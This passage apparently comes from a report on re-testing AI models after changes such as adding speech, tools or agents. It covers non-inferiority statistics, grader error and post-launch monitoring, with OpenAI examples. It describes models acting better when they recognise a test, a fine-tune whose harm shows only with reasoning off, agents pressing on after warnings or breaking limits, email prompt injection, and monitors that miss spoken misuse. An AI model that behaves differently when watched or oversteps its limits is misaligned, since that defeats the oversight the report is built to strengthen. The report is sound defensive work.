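Medical researchers made the same mistake for years, claiming that treatments were equivalent because a test had failed to find a difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence, and 67% of them made the claim on this basis.

The better method is a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse. The company first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and carries the verdict over only if the results rule out a loss that large or larger.

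Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how much the choice of rule matters. They consider an upgrade that is truly 20 points worse, where the company tolerates a drop of five points and the measurement has a standard error of ten. A rule that blocks only upgrades with detected harm would approve this one about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority test.

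A weakness of non-inferiority tests is that a poor one makes two versions look alike. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect real differences is more likely to produce a false finding of non-inferiority. If every request in the set is so blatant that any model would refuse it, Marlow Voice will match Marlow perfectly even if it refuses fewer of the less obvious requests.

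As a positive control, the testers also run the re-test on a version they know is worse, such as Marlow Voice with part of its safety training removed, and check that the re-test catches it. Kaplan did something similar by training models on harmful medical advice in increasing proportions. He also tested each unchanged model twice, and the two runs typically differed by about three points on questions about self-interest. A company that didn't repeat the test on an unchanged model might mistake a gap of that size for a real change.

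### Choosing the margin

The margin should come from the safety argument, not from what the test can achieve. Marlow refuses 99% of dangerous biology requests, and about 0.05% of all such requests succeed after its filter is applied. Suppose the company's safety argument allows a success rate of up to 0.1%. If the filter works equally well in speech, refusal failures can double from 1% to 2% without exceeding that limit, so the margin is one percentage point. If the filter works less well in speech, the company needs either a smaller margin for refusals or one margin for the whole system.

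Margins from other fields are a poor guide. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of eight percentage points among trials that used a difference in proportions. That margin may be reasonable for a treatment that is cheaper or easier to take, but it would let Marlow's refusal failures rise from 1% to 9%.

The company also has to set the margin before the test. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages later changes, because nobody can show convincingly that the results didn't influence them. The agency also considers it bad practice to choose an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size can meet it. If the company can't test enough requests to rule out a dangerous loss, it should say so and not let the feature handle those requests.

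### A worked example

Suppose a company measures the same safe rates as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, 95% in text and 93% in speech, and has set a margin of three points. (The sample sizes below are illustrative and are not OpenAI's.)

If the typed and spoken requests are separate sets of *n* items each, with safe rates *p*<sub>T</sub> in text and *p*<sub>S</sub> in speech, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the drop is:

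(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>S</sub>) + 1.645 × √[ *p*<sub>T</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>S</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>S</sub>)/*n* ]

With 500 items per modality, this is 0.02 + 1.645 × √(0.0475/500 + 0.0651/500) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points.

The company can do better by asking the same questions in both modalities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question, because some questions are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. Let *b* be the share of pairs that fail only in speech and *c* the share that fail only in text. The limit is then:

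(*b* − *c*) + 1.645 × √[ (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n* ]

Suppose 3% of pairs fail only in speech, 1% fail only in text and 4% fail in both. The failure rates are still 7% for speech and 5% for text, but the uncertainty about the difference between them is smaller.

| Design | Observed drop | Upper limit on the drop | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate items per modality | 2.0 points | 4.5 points | No |
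| 2,000 separate items per modality | 2.0 points | 3.2 points | No |
| 5,000 separate items per modality | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | Yes |
| 2,000 matched pairs | 2.0 points | 2.7 points | Yes |

The matched design passes with 4,000 answers in total, while the separate design needs several thousand more. Both passing results would also meet the stricter standard in the European Medicines Agency's draft, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. These formulas are approximations and become less reliable when failures are rare. According to *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, Nam's test has become standard for matched yes-or-no results, and Tango has developed confidence intervals compatible with it.

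A company planning such a test should allow for the possibility of failing by chance. If the true drop is two points, the model would pass a test of 2,000 pairs only about 73% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about 2,450 pairs, or nearly 7,000 items per modality if each modality used separate items.

A model can pass the re-test and still be less safe with the new modality or feature. In the matched example, the two-sided 95% interval for the drop runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 points, so speech is almost certainly less safe than text. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a similar case, in which a drug meets the standard but is measurably inferior to the drug it is compared with.

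Reporting the percentage of safe answers also makes the loss look small. Here the failure rate rose from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase, and the three-point margin would allow 8%. In biology, the same margin would let Marlow's failure rate quadruple from 1% to 4%, so the company needs a tighter margin there.

### When nothing fails

Even if a company tests 300 dangerous requests in speech and sees no failures, the true failure rate could be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 attempts. To support the figure of 0.05% for Marlow's whole system, the company would need about 6,000 attempts with no failures.

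This limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test. A determined attacker chooses requests deliberately and repeats whatever works. So the re-test also needs a period in which skilled people try to break the spoken version's safeguards, no matter how many ordinary requests the model handles safely.

### Correlated items and unreliable graders

The formulas assume that each item is independent, but test sets often contain several versions of the same question. If the company writes 200 dangerous requests and records each in ten voices, the 2,000 recordings provide far fewer than 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large.

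A rough correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *r* is the correlation between their results. With ten voices and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 2,000 matched pairs then provide as much information as about 714 independent pairs, and the upper limit rises from 2.7 to 3.2 points, which turns a pass into a failure. Adding new requests therefore helps more than adding new voices once the test covers a reasonable range of speakers.

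Graders make mistakes too, and most large tests use another AI model as the grader. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the failure rate that a grader reports to the true rate:

reported rate = *F* + (*D* − *F*) × true rate

Here *D* is the share of real failures that the grader detects and *F* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the grader detects 90% of unsafe text answers and flags 2% of safe ones. A true failure rate of 5% then appears as 6.4%. Now suppose that hesitant, rambling speech transcripts confuse the grader, so that it detects only 65% of unsafe spoken answers, while *F* stays at 2%. A true failure rate of 7% also appears as 6.4%, so the results don't show that the model fails more often in speech.

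The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers, estimate *D* and *F* from it, and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. To compare modalities, the company needs a separate sample from each. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel when they are the same before and after a change, but adding speech can alter those biases.

People don't have to label every pair, because in a matched comparison only the pairs in which exactly one version failed contribute to the estimated drop. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this to certify updates with far fewer labels. In the worked example, people would check about 80 of the 2,000 pairs. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because the grader may have missed an unsafe answer in one or both members of a pair.

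Estimates of how much graders contribute to the uncertainty depend on which sources of grader error are counted. Kaplan's study measured how often one grader scored the same answer differently and found that this accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, so more questions would help more than a better grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also counted the effect of choosing a different grader or rewording its instructions, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in safety and ideology applications. A company can account for both of these effects by grading some of the answers with a second model and a reworded prompt.

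### When the model shows less than it can do

Weak elicitation can distort a comparison if the testers try harder with one model than with the other. Suppose the company's testers spent three months finding good prompts and tools for Marlow and spend one afternoon on Marlow Voice. They will probably find that Marlow Voice is weaker, even if it isn't. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that if a claim about capability doesn't describe how the testers elicited it, it is really a claim about one testing set-up.

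Marlow Voice should therefore get its own prompts, tools and practice runs. If it accepts typed input, testers should run the capability tests both ways and use the higher score, because an attacker will choose whichever works better. It also helps to test a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a partial remedy for the tendency of most tests to underestimate worst-case risk. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a higher standard for arguing that a model is unable to cause harm. The model should fail the proxy tasks even after training aimed at them, and keep failing as developers modify it. That much effort makes sense when a version is close to its threshold, but rarely when it is 40 points below.

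A model's reasoning setting can hide a loss of safety. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on sets of medical advice in which a varying share was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice behaved almost exactly like one trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often, and harmful answers to medical questions rose from 2% to 42%. The experiment used a small model and deliberately harmful training, so the effect in a commercial voice model may be much smaller. But voice products often reduce reasoning to save time, so a good test score could realistically mislead in this way. The company should run the safeguard tests at the lowest and highest reasoning settings that customers can use.

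A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Speech could make this more likely, since few real callers sound like a synthetic voice reading a neatly worded question about anthrax. If Marlow Voice recognises the spoken test but not the typed one, the comparison will make speech look safer than it is. Kaplan had two AI judges rate how test-like his questions were and found that the most test-like ones had shifted no less than the others, though he couldn't rule out an effect. A company could run the same check, using recordings of real conversations as a comparison if users consent. It could also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. No behavioural test fully solves this problem, so a company that finds clear signs that the model recognised the test should treat a good result as weaker evidence.

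### Making the decision

An average can hide a failure in a single area of serious risk. If only 200 of the 2,000 matched pairs concern biology, and they fail at the same rates as the rest, the upper limit for biology alone is about 4.3 points, even though the overall result passes at 2.7. The company should set a margin for each area of serious risk and require every one to pass. Zhang and colleagues show that each area can use the ordinary 95% standard, because a version that is unsafe in one area must still pass that area's test. Requiring every area to pass also means that good products fail more often. A good product with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 35% chance of passing them all.

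If Marlow Voice fails, the company shouldn't keep adjusting it and rerunning the same items until it passes. In one of the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a company tried 100 slightly harmful candidates on the same test data without correcting for the number of attempts, and released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Under their procedure, a company keeps the existing model and treats any repaired version as a new attempt, normally with new test items. For Marlow Voice, that could mean leaving text as the only way to ask about biology while engineers retrain the filter.

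The decision can also differ by feature. Marlow Voice might pass the intrusion tasks but persuade too many people in the simulated calls to reset a password. The company could then carry over the cybersecurity verdict for its own app and withhold the telephone connection until that connection has safeguards.

Each update should be compared with the last fully tested version, because small losses add up. If each were compared only with the update before it, five updates that each lose 2.5 points could all pass against a three-point margin and leave the product 12.5 points less safe. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, found it regularly in simulations of simple approval rules for medical software. Always comparing with the fully tested version limits the total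 loss, but repeated testing still gives a bad update more chances to pass by luck, so the company also needs to control the error rate over the whole series of tests.

Finally, the company should record what the result covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends timestamping evidence and linking it to earlier versions, so a later reviewer can tell which comparison supports which claim.

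### The least re-test for each kind of change

The minimums below are a judgement based on how earlier products behaved, and no rule prescribes them. They assume that the parent model's tests were sound. A parent close to its threshold needs more than these minimums. The capability column applies where the parent is below a threshold, and the safeguards column applies where the verdict depends on safeguards.

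| Change | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| New preset voice or speaking style, with the same weights and tools | None | A short check of refusals and of the audio itself |
| Unchanged text model in a speech-to-text chain | Native tasks for any new route, such as phone calls | Matched typed and spoken requests through the whole chain, with noise and difficult names |
| Native audio model trained from the parent | A sample of the parent's hardest dangerous tasks without refusals, typed and spoken, plus native tasks | Matched pairs in each high-risk area, with human recordings, interruptions and long conversations; typed requests again |
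| Image or video input | Tasks in the dangerous area that depend on an image; live tasks if the product has a camera | Requests that depend on a picture, not only on writing in it; long recordings for video; typed requests again if the text model's weights changed |
| New tool, such as a browser or terminal | The affected tests with the tool on, and the parent run alongside | Multi-step tasks in the finished product |
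| More or less reasoning time | The affected tests at the longest setting | The same requests at the shortest and longest settings |
| Delegation to a stronger model, or a new background model | None for the voice model if it is unchanged; the stronger model's own verdict applies to the product | Dangerous requests sent through the voice model to the stronger one |
| Further training in an unrelated field | A short sample from each area, compared with the parent | A repeat of the parent's refusal tests |
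| Further training in or near a dangerous field | The full tests for that field | A new assessment for that field |
| Fewer refusals for approved customers | None, if the parent's tests already used a version without refusals | A new argument based on who has access and how the company monitors them |
| A series of small updates | A comparison with the last fully tested version | The same comparison, with matched items |

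## Checking a carried-over verdict after launch

Even if a developer re-tests well and carries the verdict over correctly, the verdict can stop applying to the product after launch. The case for reusing it usually rests partly on facts about the product, such as which tools it has, who can use it and which model runs in the background. Another team can change any of these months later without changing the weights that the testers examined.

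GPT-Live-1 went through such changes within months. In July 2026, OpenAI relied on the voice model's lack of broad tools in its cybersecurity argument and promised to reassess before enabling more tools.

### From ChatGPT to the telephone

On 10 September, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 through its API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own software. OpenAI's announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), describes telephone support, custom voices, and delegation to GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. The services in OpenAI's *GPT-Live partner integrations* can place calls as well as answer them, so a developer can build a product that phones strangers.

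In OpenAI's developer documentation, the background model has the tools. In the standard setup, an OpenAI model fills this role and can search the web, run code, use a command line or operate a computer. In the alternative, called client delegation, the developer's own software handles the request and can use any model or service. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page lists function calling among the voice model's features, but according to OpenAI's migration guide, the background model chooses which functions to call.

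| What OpenAI relied on in July | Position after the API release |
|---|---|
| The voice model has no broad tools of its own | Apparently unchanged, since the background model chooses the tools |
| The voice model can't run code | Apparently unchanged, for the same reason |
| Delegated work gets the background model's safeguards | Still true, but the developer picks the model, and another company's model may have weak safeguards |
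| The content-safety tests used the same delegation as the product | No longer true of every product, since developers can choose different background models |

The two conditions about tools still seem to hold, but the protection that delegation provided now depends on the developer's choice. That matters more where speech itself helps an attacker, as in a call to a help desk, than it does for typed questions. Anyone who wants a dangerous answer from an unprotected model can already type to it directly.

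The September announcement doesn't mention a reassessment. OpenAI may have done one and kept it internal, since it promised to reassess, not to publish the result. It may also have decided that the promise didn't apply, because the new tools belong to the background model and a telephone line is arguably not a tool. Or it may have overlooked the promise. The announcement doesn't favour any of these explanations, so the omission isn't evidence of a breach. The problem is the wording of the promise, because two careful people could disagree about whether the September changes triggered it.

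The timing of the check is also unclear. jambonz's *OpenAI GPT Live*, a guide for connecting the model to telephone systems, describes a limited-access trial in which the model could already answer calls and use a weather function. A promise to check something "before enabling" a feature should specify whether a trial with selected customers counts as enabling it.

Custom voices changed a different condition. OpenAI had restricted GPT-4o to preset voices, but developers can now create a voice for GPT-Live from a recording or a written description, according to OpenAI's prompting guide. The July red-teaming result on voice cloning helps little here, because it came from people trying to misuse the model, and copying a voice is now a feature. Customers have to apply for custom voices, so the protection depends on how well OpenAI checks the applicants.

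OpenAI was more open about an earlier API release. On 24 April, it updated the GPT-5.5 system card to describe the safeguards for using that model through the API. Outsiders would know that someone had considered telephone calls if OpenAI added even one similar dated sentence about them.

### GPT-Live-1.1

The next version reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and developers on 19 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* (自由時報, *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026). It recognises speech more accurately and is better with letters and digits. It still does not accept images or video, and a background model still does the work that needs tools.

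Two of these seemingly harmless improvements could affect safety. A model that recognizes speech more accurately may lose the accidental protection that GPT-realtime-2 got from misunderstanding requests. Accuracy with letters and digits is also what a caller needs to take down a password. A developer would therefore have reason to repeat the spoken refusal tests even if the new version had no added knowledge of biology or hacking.

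OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the company did not rely on the July card alone to cover it. Whether a lower score in such a card casts doubt on a carried-over verdict depends on the subject tested. A small drop on emotional reliance would not undermine a cybersecurity verdict, but a drop on illicit behaviour would be a good reason to rerun the biology refusal tests.

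### What OpenAI repeated for dots

Dots are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can hand work to other agents and follow up by email or text message. When OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, it added an appendix to Astra's system card. OpenAI reused Astra's High verdict in biology and Critical verdict in cybersecurity without new capability tests, and concentrated on the features that set dots apart, working for long periods and acting without being asked.

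| Treatment | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reused | Biology and cybersecurity capability; Astra's safety training and refusal tests | Same verdicts as Astra |
| Rerun with time budgets from 4 minutes to a simulated year | Pressing on after a warning | 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, against 17.4% for Astra at its highest reasoning budget |
| Rerun in the software around dots | Blocking high-risk cybersecurity requests | 87.5% blocked, against 85% in Codex |
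| New | Malicious emails hidden among ordinary ones | No successful attacks in 100 runs with 166 malicious emails each |
| New | Adapting when permissions or the task change partway through | 45 of 49 cases passed |
| New | Staying within limits over a series of tasks | Moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten |

Reusing the cybersecurity verdict is easy to defend because Astra was already at the top threshold. The more important question was whether the safeguards still worked, which OpenAI tested. If the comparison of block rates used 40 requests, the 2.5-point difference would be one request.

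The new tests, which used a series of tasks, were worth running because a test of single tasks would have made an agent that works for weeks look much safer than it is. If every intervening task posed the same risk, a violation rate of 8.6% with five tasks would imply about 16% with ten and 59% with 50. The rate might level off, however, and the violations were moderate, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks.

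None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded, but they came in only 100 runs, so the 95% upper limit on the share of runs with a successful attack is about 3%.

The appendix's capability section leaves out AI self-improvement, the one area where Astra was below High. Longer work and help from other agents could plausibly raise performance there. OpenAI may have found that Astra's own tests already covered this, but one sentence explaining the omission would have let readers judge. The appendix is still far more useful than a statement that Astra's verdict applies to dots, because readers can see most of what OpenAI repeated and what it didn't.

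### What a card should record

A system card can support later checks only if its entries are specific enough for someone to notice when they stop being true. For Marlow Voice, useful entries might look like this:

| Entry | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | "Based on Marlow" | Marlow, build of 3 March, tested without refusals at the highest reasoning setting |
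| Tests reused | "Marlow's results apply" | All of Marlow's March biology capability tests |
| Tests rerun | "Additional voice testing" | Marlow's 40 hardest intrusion tasks and 2,000 matched pairs of requests, with both models' scores |
| Conditions | "Limited access to tools" | The voice model calls no tools; the background model is the March build of Marlow; no outgoing calls; preset voices only |
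| Events that end the verdict | "We will reassess as needed" | Any of those conditions changes; someone finds a serious flaw in Marlow's tests; the monitor catches far fewer harmful requests in speech than in text |
| Renewal | None | A named team reviews the verdict by 1 September, or it lapses |

Exact versions matter because a model can change while its name stays the same. Developers access GPT-Live-1 through a single undated name. OpenAI's documentation suggests GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol as the background model. OpenAI published an update to both on 7 October and another to Luna on 29 October.

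The parent model's results can also change. OpenAI's dated change log for Astra includes health scores corrected after a faulty test set-up and a note that some alignment tests had newer versions. A team that had copied the old figures into its own card would need to know about these corrections. Dots will face a similar question if OpenAI moves them to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers that model, which is High in AI self-improvement, unlike the Astra that OpenAI tested for dots.

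When an event ends a verdict, the company should stop relying on the old conclusion until someone has done the check that the change calls for, which doesn't have to be a full round of tests. But if too many events triggered checks, staff would soon approve exceptions without reading them.

The conditions therefore belong in the release process as well as on the card. Suppose the company's software blocks Marlow Voice from connecting to any background model that isn't on an approved list. An engineer who wants to use a new one then has to ask for a review, even if they have never read the card. OpenAI's API gives developers much more freedom, letting them replace the background model or its tools during a call. A verdict for a product that open has to cover the most capable combination OpenAI allows, or depend on safeguards that work with any model the developer chooses.

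Developers have a fair reason to withhold some of this information. OpenAI keeps parts of its Safeguards Reports internal because the details could help attackers, and a published list of what a monitor misses in speech would help them too. There is little such risk in publishing version names, which tests were reused, and which events end a verdict.

### What monitoring can and can't reveal

Once a product is in use, its developer can watch how people use it. In its GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI said that these online measurements give early signals of how common a problem is and how users' behaviour is changing, while offline tests focus on difficult conversations close to the worst case. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that its frequency is hard to measure and less informative than the worst case.

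Suppose Marlow Voice handles a million calls a month, and ten of them are from people seriously trying to get help with a pathogen. A monitor that catches 80% of such calls and wrongly flags one harmless call in a thousand produces about 1,008 flags, eight of them real, which reviewers can manage. But if the monitor catches only 20% of such calls because it was tuned on typed text, there is about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that it catches none of the ten, and the company may wrongly conclude that no one tried that month.

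The company could check the monitor in use by having staff place 100 harmful test calls and type the same 100 requests. If the monitor caught 90 of the typed requests but only 60 of the calls, the company would know, without waiting for a real attack, that its safeguards argument no longer held for speech.

Some misuse would remain hard to see even with a good monitor:

- **Words without the sound.** OpenAI warns developers that GPT-Live's transcripts may contain mistakes, and a transcript also leaves out a desperate tone or a copied voice.
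- **Work done elsewhere.** With client delegation, OpenAI can monitor the conversation but may not see what another company's model does between the request and the answer.
- **Pictures sent separately.** GPT-Live takes no images, so a developer has to send a photo to another model. A monitor on the call might hear only "What should I do with this one?"
- **A dishonest developer.** OpenAI lets developers follow transcripts and delegated tasks from their own servers. This helps an honest company supervise its voice agent, but not when the company itself is running the scam.

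A background task may continue after the speech stops. According to OpenAI's documentation, neither interrupting the conversation nor giving an instruction to change the subject cancels the task. A developer who tests whether a safeguard can end a harmful call should also check that the agent working in the background has stopped.

Audio watermarks help investigate misuse after it happens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported GPT-Live audio has carried a hidden mark since 31 July, and a public tool can detect it. A help desk might be able to confirm that the voice on a suspicious call came from OpenAI, but only if someone recorded the call and thought to check it. A poor telephone recording may not preserve the mark.

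Monitoring is also slow to provide evidence about biological risk. Someone who gets good laboratory advice in March may not use it until autumn, and their later conversations may not show that they succeeded. Monitoring can reveal that a safeguard is failing, but months without a detected incident don't establish that Marlow Voice is below a capability threshold.

If the company finds a serious failure, it can often switch off the feature responsible, such as outgoing calls, and keep the rest of the product running. It should then check every other product that reused the same test or monitor.
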